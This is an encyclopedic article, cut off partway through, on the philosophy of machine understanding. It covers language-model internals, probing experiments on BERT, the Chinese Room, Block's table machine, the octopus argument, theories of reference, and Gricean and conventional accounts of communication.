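# Whether AI systems can understand others, and what makes one machine's output intelligible to another

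## Language models, inner states and what understanding can mean

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study whether an AI system can have inner states that deserve the name "understanding", and whether those states could be about things such as words, falling objects, people or other machines. The question arose before computers existed. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall that Descartes could imagine a machine that spoke, but not one that gave a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. Chatbots now do roughly that, and the debate has moved on to what this ability shows about understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two contradictory reactions to such systems. One is that they must have real understanding to do what they do, and the other is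 that their failures show they have none.

Most of the current debate concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to answer questions, reason or act.

### From tokens to internal states and back

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer.

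Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary; "strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model maps each token to a list of numbers, which starts out generic and changes from layer to layer as the model incorporates context. Transformers, the dominant design, do this with an operation called attention, which computes for each token a weighted mix of information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about "class" to the list for "it". These lists are the model's internal states, also known as activations or hidden states. BERT, a small older model discussed again below, has 12 layers and a list of 768 numbers for every token at every layer.

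The model uses its final states to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). For example, "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". Software generates an answer one token at a time by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer text.

Training sets the weights. During pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual next token, across text that often runs to trillions of words, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining adjusts the weights again, using examples of good responses and human rankings of the model's answers. A further stage teaches the most advanced models to produce written reasoning, called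 a chain of thought, before the answer. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, while the internal states differ from one conversation to the next.

A language model's training objective does not settle whether the model understands anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot understand because it only predicts tokens. People who reason this way overlook posttraining and treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favored reproduction, but animals also do other things. Finding out whether a model understands requires studying the trained network.

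### Three different questions

"Does it understand?" can mean at least three things, and people often slide between them.

One question is whether a model understands what a word such as "strawberry" means. Freeborn would split this question in two, because a system might grasp the regularities of human language without grasping the world that language describes, and the two claims need different evidence.

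Understanding can also mean what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants, and to predict their behavior from that. A model could use every word in a story correctly and still misjudge what a character believes if that character left the room before a key event.

Whether one machine's output is intelligible to another depends on whether the receiver can use the output's content. An effect on the receiver is not enough, since a string of nonsense can also change a model's answer. Two networks might exchange lists of numbers that help the receiver solve its task, without using words and without either network grasping what the other believes. A system might also observe another long enough to predict its behavior well, yet be unable to use any of its messages.

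### Who understands what

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) separates such questions by treating understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T, so that every claim has the form "S understands T". The three questions above differ in T. They may also differ in what "understands" means, because understanding a programming language is perhaps not the same sort of thing as understanding a person.

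S needs specifying as well, and Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What S is | A question about machines | A question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A type of technique or architecture | Do transformer language models understand language? | Does the human species understand language? |
| Trained system | A particular network after training | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
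| Embedded system | A trained system with tools or help | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand logic? |
| Distributed system | Several systems and resources as one unit | Do GPT-4 and its prompter together understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

Evidence about understanding at one level does not necessarily apply at another. One trained network's failure is weak evidence about language models as a class, and a network's success with a search engine belongs to the two together. In a distributed system, such as a group of models that solve problems by exchanging messages, the understanding need not reside in any single part. Many commercial products also route each query to one of several models, so an outside tester may not know which system they tested.

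### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare accounts of the relation itself using two imaginary programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. For two seconds, it returns 19.6 meters. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be wrong about a real object where the table is right. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the items right and EQUATION gets 76%.

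Dr Benchmark, an invented character, holds that the program LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, because good performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode prefers the program EQUATION, because it captures something about how the data came about. They agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about whether the score constitutes understanding or is only evidence for it, and more testing would not settle that disagreement.

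Dr Decode has a model-based account, on which understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly contains the relationship between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers, so on this account EQUATION understands more, whatever the two systems score. Such accounts are weak when an internal property doesn't affect what the system does. If a person regularly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, few would say they understood it just because a scan had found the law encoded in their brain.

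On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance or patterns of behavior. Judged by test scores alone, LOOK-UP comes out ahead by seven points. But people who use benchmarks generally care about cases beyond the benchmark. For a time of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 meters, while LOOK-UP has no entry. An ability-based account that gives weight to generalization therefore also favors EQUATION. The 83% partly reflected which times were tested, since LOOK-UP would have scored zero on a test made up only of times missing from the table.

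A slightly better table complicates this. Suppose LOOK-UP held the ideal values and filled gaps by drawing a straight line between neighboring entries. For 2.5 seconds it would return 31.9 meters, which is close. But if the line between two and three seconds were extended to ten seconds, it would give 216 meters, where the formula gives 490. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated skeptic who thinks language models are similarly reliable between familiar examples (interpolation) and unreliable beyond them (extrapolation). It is also hard to specify how far an ability extends on an ability-based account. If EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum.

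Either account can add further requirements, such as one about causal history, or etiology, under which the model or ability must have come from the right source. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but the system has never met her. Anyone inclined to say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, since nothing inside the system differs. The requirement cannot rank the two programs until their histories are specified. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to objects falling through air on Earth, which might support a claim that it understands that narrow target, but hardly that it understands gravity. The example does not specify EQUATION's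 history, although its accuracy suggests that measurements shaped it somehow. The requirement can also conflict with ability, because training on machine-written text can improve a model's performance while weakening its link to the world.

The other possible requirement is about experience, or phenomenology. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother may think her teenage daughter does not yet know what love is, although the girl uses the word perfectly well. She lacks the experience. This requirement does not readily separate LOOK-UP from EQUATION, though it may explain part of the appeal of the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages from a rule book. The requirement is also the hardest to apply, because there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

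A real network can resemble either program, or first one and then the other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training data, then abruptly starts to get new cases right. Its internal complexity typically falls at that point, as if a compact rule had replaced a large table. Beckmann and Queloz count the grasp of such rules as the highest of three tiers of understanding, above the grasp of facts and, at the bottom, concepts. They also stress that rules and memorized shortcuts coexist within a single model. If so, whether a language model is a LOOK-UP or an EQUATION has to be asked separately for each task.

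### Performance and competence

Even if understanding is an ability, researchers have to infer it from a limited number of answers. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. A model can perform well without competence because the test items were in its training data or because a superficial cue happens to go with the right answer. A model can also have the competence and still perform badly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers models that fail at spelling tasks with "strawberry". A model that receives the word as three tokens has no direct access to its letters, so its failure is more like a limit of perception than a limit of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may be unable to answer a test about a character's false belief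 in the required format, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

Current models can answer an easy question correctly once and still fail on a repeat or a close variant. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in all. The estimate averaged 85.8% for the top five.

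That is a real drop, but smaller than random errors would produce. With an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, a model would get all sixteen attempts right in only about 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, and across the benchmark 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. This looks more like the strawberry case than a general lack of competence. The same five models also got at least one of sixteen attempts right in every family, but this is weaker evidence because a lucky guess would sometimes be enough.

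Individual human raters also made mistakes, solving 90.8% of the original questions in the final set. Millière and Rathkopf, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the term anthropocentric bias for denying a model competence because it falls short of a standard that humans also miss. The opposite error is to credit a model with a human capacity because its output looks human.

### When an internal state is about something

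A particular difficulty for model-based claims is determining when an internal state is *about* anything. Machine learning researchers often call any internal state a representation. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner find broad agreement on two conditions.

The information condition requires the state to reliably carry information about the feature in question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a minimal mathematical version in which I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) must be greater than zero. H(R) measures how unpredictable the state R is, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable it remains once one knows the feature z. The use condition requires the information to help guide what the system does. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk is not using it as a map.

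Millière and Buckner illustrate both conditions with subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that simply matched the nearest noun would put "is". Suppose researchers hypothesize that a model represents the subject's grammatical number. To test whether its internal states contain this information, they train a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell singular from plural using those states alone, and check it on new sentences. To test whether the model uses the information, they intervene by changing one internal state while holding the rest fixed, and observe the effect. If erasing the number information makes the model choose the wrong verbs, the model was using it.

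Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, ran this experiment on BERT, which fills in a blanked-out word from the text on both sides. Their probe computes σ(θᵀr + b), where r is the list of 768 numbers for a word, θ a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns the sum into a probability that the word is singular. To erase the information the probe used, they multiplied r by I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖², where I is the identity matrix. This removes only the part of r that lies along θ. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until such probes could no longer extract grammatical number. Before the erasure, probes could recover nearly all the information about grammatical number from nouns. Afterwards, BERT was worse at choosing the verb.

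The experiment also shows why finding information in a model is not enough to show that the model uses it. Lasri and colleagues trained a probe on nouns and verbs together, and it could identify grammatical number almost perfectly. But when they erased what this probe had found from the position of the missing verb, BERT's choices hardly changed. BERT encoded number differently for nouns and verbs, and the joint probe had picked up a pattern that the model barely relied on at that position.

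Defining representation by information and use still leaves out the possibility of error. Suppose that flies trigger a certain neural state in a frog, and that bees occasionally do too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. Millière and Buckner conclude that a representation must be able to be wrong, since otherwise nothing distinguishes it from a mere effect. The usual solution is to say that the state is about what it is supposed to detect, and that a history of selection determines this function. That history is evolution for frogs and would be training for language models, since training shapes internal states according to how much they help with the task.

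Such a standard lets researchers examine mistakes. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the model's internal state as plural, and shifting that state toward singular corrects the verb, then the model probably misrepresented the subject. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a similar example, in which BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if an internal state can incorrectly mark a noun as a verb.

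Harding therefore adds possible misrepresentation as a third criterion, alongside information and use, arguing that it explains a system's failures as use explains its successes. Yetman rejects the addition because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who follows a correct map with the compass reversed will get lost every time, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that gets everything else wrong. Yetman seems right about explanation, but without some standard of error we still can't say whether the frog's neural state is about flies.

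## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can understand

Many philosophers have tried to settle by argument alone whether machines can understand. The best-known attempt predates language models by decades.

### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle attacked "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

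Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives, identifying each symbol only by its shape. The people outside regard what he receives as stories and questions, and what he returns as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean.

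The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* breaks the reasoning into steps, which come to this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. The man in the room could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

By 1984 Searle had a more general version of the argument. He held that programs are purely formal because they handle symbols only by their shape (syntax), while minds have contents because their states mean something (semantics). He added the premise that syntax alone neither constitutes meaning nor is sufficient for it, and concluded that no program is sufficient for a mind. The Chinese room example is meant to support the premise about syntax, which would need other support if the example failed.

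Searle denied that running a program could ever be enough by itself for thinking. He still thought that machines could think, because human brains are machines and they think. He left open whether a machine made of different materials could think too.

The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. On this view, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorized everything and did the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too.

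Searle's argument that the man could memorize the program is weaker than it looks. In a response described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland notes that modules in our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one could not solve those equations themselves. Similarly, a part of the man might understand Chinese even if he does not. David Cole asks what happens if someone outside the room writes "How tall are you?" in Chinese. The answer won't give the man's height. If anyone understands this conversation, it is someone whose memories and beliefs come from the program, so philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. A defender of strong AI can therefore accept step 2 and restate step 1 to claim only that running the program creates understanding somewhere. This blocks Searle's conclusion but gives no reason to think there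 is any understanding in the room.

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle points out that this abandons strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and has gained only more symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot may provide the wrong kind of causal connection between the symbols and the world. Fodor seems right that the failure of one kind of connection doesn't rule out the others, though he admitted that nobody knew which kinds would be right.

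In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes, and the man opens and closes the valves according to the rules. Searle argues that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. This example is weaker than the original room because the reader has to rely on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, whereas the man in the original room can at least report that he doesn't know Chinese.

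Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that his Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought intuitions about such cases were unreliable. They imagined someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker said the magnet example slows the waves down until we no longer see them as light, and the Chinese room similarly slows down thinking.

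Searle said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program, and in principle it applies to language models too. A person could do a model's arithmetic on paper. A model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, requires roughly a billion multiplications per token. At one multiplication per second, each token would take about 32 years.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, nevertheless argues that the change in technology matters, because people find the Chinese room persuasive on the basis of a picture of AI that was accurate in 1980. In the rule book, "mountain" and "river" are related only as the rules explicitly state. A language model learns its weights from data, and its internal states for related words are systematically related. Kim doesn't claim that this refutes Searle, and it doesn't affect step 2, since nobody would learn Chinese by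 doing the model's multiplications. But it strengthens the virtual mind reply, because the system now contains a more plausible candidate for the thing that understands.

### Block's table machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked a refined version of the Turing test that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Block imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always responds sensibly, perhaps basing the responses on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types sentence A, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its next sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine looks for a conversation that begins A, B, C, and so on.

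Block's machine would pass any hour-long test, but he holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. The program LOOK-UP, which has a table of falling times, is a much smaller machine of the same kind.

Nobody could build the full version of Block's machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were defining intelligence, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

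That is a fair reply, but it also means the example gives no reason to think actual chatbots work this way, and they are not literally table machines. A model with a trillion weights stores only 10¹² numbers. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models memorize some training passages word for word, but that their capacity for memorization is limited and they produce text absent from their training data.

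Another of Block's examples is harder to dismiss. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but he is copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a good answer might reproduce some person's thinking even if the wording is new. Plausible chess moves, for instance, are less impressive from a model whose training data included thousands of games. But if a machine had general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, Block would credit the resulting intelligence to the machine rather than its designers. The question for a language model is therefore how much of its performance comes from such mechanisms and how much from reproducing human thinking.

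### "It only predicts tokens"

Saying that a language model predicts tokens describes its task but not how the network performs it. A common dismissal of language models overlooks this difference by moving from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens", a mistake called the redescription fallacy. A network that correctly continues "17 × 24 =" with "408" may have memorized the answer or done the arithmetic, and either method counts as predicting tokens.

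Exposing the fallacy does not show that a model does more than retrieve and recombine. Some researchers say abilities such as translation emerge from training on prediction, without anyone deliberately teaching them. Skeptics answer that one can often trace these abilities to examples in the training data. Some arguments from a model's design or training are also not fallacious. Complexity theorists have proved that transformers can't solve certain problems under particular constraints, and a model can hardly learn something its training provides no information about.

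### Grounding and the octopus

Stevan Harnad described the grounding problem in 1990. As Millière and Buckner explain, no one could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more words and never to the things they stand for. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. Form here is the text itself, and they define meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate with it.

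In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, but later a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because helping would require connecting words to real objects such as sticks and bears.

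The octopus argument conflates a claim about performance with a claim about meaning. The octopus supposedly cannot give a useful reply to an unfamiliar request, and it supposedly cannot know what "stick" refers to, whatever it replies.

The performance claim looks doubtful. The reply that A needs is text. To produce it, the octopus would have to know how sticks, bears and people affect one another, and the islanders' messages could convey much of this if they had talked enough about tools and animals. If they hadn't, the octopus would fail for lack of data, not because text can't convey the information. Chatbots can now converse on virtually any subject, and they can give advice about improvised weapons. They are an imperfect test, because their training data include plenty of bear attacks and because Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, while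 chatbots also go through posttraining. But their success still makes it hard to believe that a system that learns from text must fail at this sort of request.

The claim about meaning holds up better. If the islanders often gave each other directions, the octopus could learn that "left" is the opposite of "right", and that someone facing north who turns left will face west. It might even give A flawless directions. But the messages would be exactly the same in a mirror image of both islands and everyone on them, so the octopus couldn't learn from them which side is left. Bender and Koller are right that text can leave out facts of this kind. Still, a single labeled picture would supply the missing fact, and the octopus would need to learn very little else about directions.

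A model may not need pictures to have internal states that are about the world. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière, which assumes that a state is about what training selected it to track. People write partly in response to the world, so text gives a model an indirect causal link to it. Predicting the next token seems to select only for tracking words. But when developers also train a model on human preferences, they reward factual accuracy, which could select for states that track the world. If so, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for such states. One weakness is that human raters can reward only what seems accurate to them, so the same training might partly select for sounding right.

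### Where a machine's words could get their meaning

Other replies to Bender and Koller start from theories of what gives human words their meaning. Millière and Buckner describe several, along with their difficulties.

On Saul Kripke's theory of reference, a name refers to its bearer through a chain of uses that leads back to an initial act of naming. People who have only overheard the name "Gödel", and believe mostly false things about him, can still ask a question about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right history. "Bear" in the octopus's messages would then refer to bears, because the octopus got the word from people who used it for bears.

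Kripke, however, required each new speaker to intend to use a name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and it is unclear whether language models can intend anything. Koch answers that their design serves the same purpose, because developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. This allows a model's words to refer, but it sets a low bar for reference. The words on a photocopy also refer to things, though the photocopier does not understand them. The causal account may therefore show that a model's output is meaningful without showing that the model understands it.

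Piantadosi and Hill propose that concepts such as justice and "perpetual motion machine" get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. One can't point to justice as one can point to a bear, and no perpetual motion machine exists, yet both terms are meaningful. They also propose that models can learn these relations because human writing is full of evidence about them.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* uses a toy map that places animals by how lethal and how fast they are. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). Language models learn maps with thousands of dimensions, on which words with similar meanings tend to be close together. Nonzero concludes that Searle's claim that computers have syntax but no semantics is no longer true.

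But if the two axes are swapped, putting the rattlesnake at (3, 8) and moving the others accordingly, all the distances stay the same. Distances alone therefore can't determine which axis stands for speed, just as the messages couldn't determine which side was left. In response to such worries, Nonzero argues that many models now also process images, and that this connects the map to the things on it.

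Millière and Buckner raise further objections. Ned Block, who devised the table machine and a version of this theory, wanted a concept's role to include links to perception and action. Statistical associations between words may also fall short of the inferences that are supposed to make up a concept's role. And if a word's meaning depends on the whole web, any change to the web could change every meaning. Two models with slightly different training would then never mean quite the same thing by "bear", and neither would two people. But people still manage to warn each other about bears, so the theory needs at least some notion of similar meaning.

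Lederman and Mahowald defend a more modest view, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models are a cultural technology whose output has only derivative meaning, inherited from the human writing in the training data. On this view, the model need not understand anything.

Lederman and Mahowald also identify a problem for their own view, bibliotechnism. Language models seem able to coin names for new things, including things they have just made. Suppose a model draws a cat out of keyboard characters and names one part of the drawing "the flurb". No human has ever used this word for this thing, so there is no meaning for the model to inherit. Their solution is that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behavior. It could then intend "flurb" to name that part of the drawing. But a model with such intentions contributes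 some meaning of its own, which bibliotechnism was meant to avoid. Whether useful attributions are enough for real intentions is also disputed. Pepp suggests instead that coining a name may require only a more basic capacity to have an object in mind, which models might have without any beliefs.

### Whether understanding needs consciousness

None of these accounts of meaning mentions experience, which some philosophers think is the most important thing. Searle's view on this was not entirely clear in 1980. His paper does mention consciousness, though Nonzero claims it never does, but the argument doesn't explicitly rely on it. By 2010 he was saying that the room showed that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something).

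Roger Penrose said that understanding, as people normally use the word, requires some awareness. He made this claim in a debate with the philosopher Emanuele Severino, published in 2022 and quoted in *Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi. This appeal to ordinary usage isn't decisive, because people also say that dogs and toddlers understand words, usually without first considering the animal's or child's subjective experience.

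Terry Horgan's 2013 version is stronger. He holds that a system's states can be about something in their own right only if the system has inner states with the right kind of experiential character. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. If that view and Horgan's are both right, current models probably understand nothing, however well they perform.

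Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi defend the opposite view. They argue that meaning has a structure that does not depend on anyone's experience. For example, once Évariste Galois and others had introduced the mathematical concept of a group, there were facts about groups that nobody had yet thought of. In their view, a system that responds to such structure can understand even if it experiences nothing. They agree with Searle that nothing in his original room understands Chinese, but they attribute this to the crude rule book, which contains no model of how meanings relate.

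This structure alone gives their argument little support, since a textbook on group theory also contains plenty of it but doesn't understand anything. Their argument depends on whether language models respond to meaning in the relevant way. They also appeal to quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people combine concepts. Even if the same mathematics fits human and machine language, that would be a similarity in how people and machines handle meaning, which Horgan could accept without giving up his requirement.

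An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how hard it is to say what experience adds to understanding. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer "12", but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If you understood the actual question, understanding it didn't require the matching experience. If you didn't, the processing that gave the right answer wasn't enough for understanding. Both conclusions have some appeal, perhaps because "understand" normally covers the processing and the experience together. Kim proposes asking about each separately. That would resolve much of the disagreement with Penrose, which is largely about usage, but it would not satisfy Horgan, who thinks that without experience the processing isn't about anything.

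### What research on trained models could settle

Researchers can check whether a model retrieves its answers or computes them. They can give it problems absent from its training data, or change its internal states and see whether its answers change as they would if it were using a general method. The results of these tests are the evidence that matters for comparing the model with Block's machine and for assessing the claim that it "only predicts tokens".

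Researchers could also test the octopus's supposed failure more fairly with a model trained only to predict text than with a commercial chatbot. They could remove every discussion of fighting off animals from the training text, then ask the model for help with the bear. A good answer would refute the performance claim, but no answer could refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller could still say that A was reading meaning into the reply.

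The theories of meaning can only partly be tested this way. Researchers can find out whether a model's internal states play the roles that Piantadosi and Hill describe, but not whether playing those roles amounts to meaning something. They can also check whether a model keeps using "flurb" for the same part of the cat when the drawing changes, which would support the idea that it is keeping track of the thing it named. But no measurement will show whether Kripke was right to require an intention, since that is a question about what reference is.

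Such findings can't affect the Chinese Room argument. Whatever researchers discover a trained network doing, a person with enough paper could do the same without learning Chinese. Anyone who accepts Searle's premise about syntax should therefore reach the same verdict about every future program, however capable. Horgan's requirement is different, because whether a model has experiences may well be a matter of fact. But researchers can't yet tell whether any trained model meets that requirement, because there is no accepted way to detect experience.

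## Philosophical accounts of how one speaker understands another

Understanding a speaker often takes more than knowing what their words mean. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may be asking you to close the window, although the sentence doesn't mention a window. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how people work out what a speaker means, and one can try applying each to a pair of machines.

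Imagine a camera system that can see which of two doors is open, and a robot that can't see but has to go through the open one. The camera system can send the robot only a high or a low beep. The accounts disagree about what it would take for the robot to understand a beep.

### Grice: recognizing an intention

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two kinds of meaning. If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Grice called the first kind natural and the second nonnatural, and he tried to explain the second.

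Telling someone something takes more than causing them to believe it, even on purpose and openly. People who see a man put on a tailcoat tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but he isn't telling them so by putting it on. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, produces a belief on purpose but hasn't told the detective anything. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to realize that he wants this, but he hasn't told her so, because the head would convince her anyway.

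Grice explained what it is to mean something by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of another man being too familiar with Mr. X's wife would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought the artist was trying to inform him and not just doodling. Roughly, then, to mean something by x is to produce x intending to affect an audience by getting them to recognize that intention. To understand the speaker, the audience has to recognize the intention.

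Grice added that this recognition must give the audience a reason and not merely act as a cause. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognizes a special grunt as a request to blush. Recognition causes the blush, but Grice denied that the grunt means anything, because the man has no control over whether he blushes.

If the robot could download the camera's picture, that would be like the photograph, since the picture would be just as useful if the camera had sent it by accident. A beep is more like the drawing. But a robot that simply turns left at every high beep isn't recognizing any intention. Even a robot that ignores beeps from the camera's self-test could just be following a rule such as "ignore the first ten seconds". A language model that reads another model's bug report and considers whether the other model was trying to inform it or to hide a mistake is a better candidate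 for recognizing an intention. If a machine directly changed the robot's internal states so that it turned left, that would be like the grunt, but without the recognition.

Grice's account also requires the sender to have intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models don't have the right ones. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she is talking about the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention matters to what she said, even when her listeners interpret her differently. That intention can be a connection between her concept of the animal and her words, and need not be an explicit thought.

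Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even this much. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, but that is true only of the list a transformer starts with, before attention adds context. They also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens, which is the redescription fallacy again. Neither reason is convincing, but it doesn't follow that models have the intentions Grice required.

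Even on this view, people can gain knowledge from a model's output, so one model could still use another's text, roughly as a doctor uses spots to diagnose a disease. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a version in which Sita overhears the sentence and reports it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker had in mind. Her report gets its meaning from that speaker. A machine could similarly pass on a message perfectly without being able to use it.

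### Lewis and Skyrms: signals as conventions

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how signals could get their meaning without anyone first agreeing on it in words. He defined a convention as a regular way of behaving, such as driving on the right, that solves a coordination problem. In such a problem, people want to fit their behavior together and could do so in more than one way. W. V. Quine remarked in the book's foreword that for all we care, "big" could have meant "small".

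Lewis started from a story about the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British were coming by land and two if by sea, so that Paul Revere could prepare the right defense. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that the sender follows a rule from states of the world to signs, and the receiver follows one from signs to acts. The payoffs depend on how well the acts fit the states.

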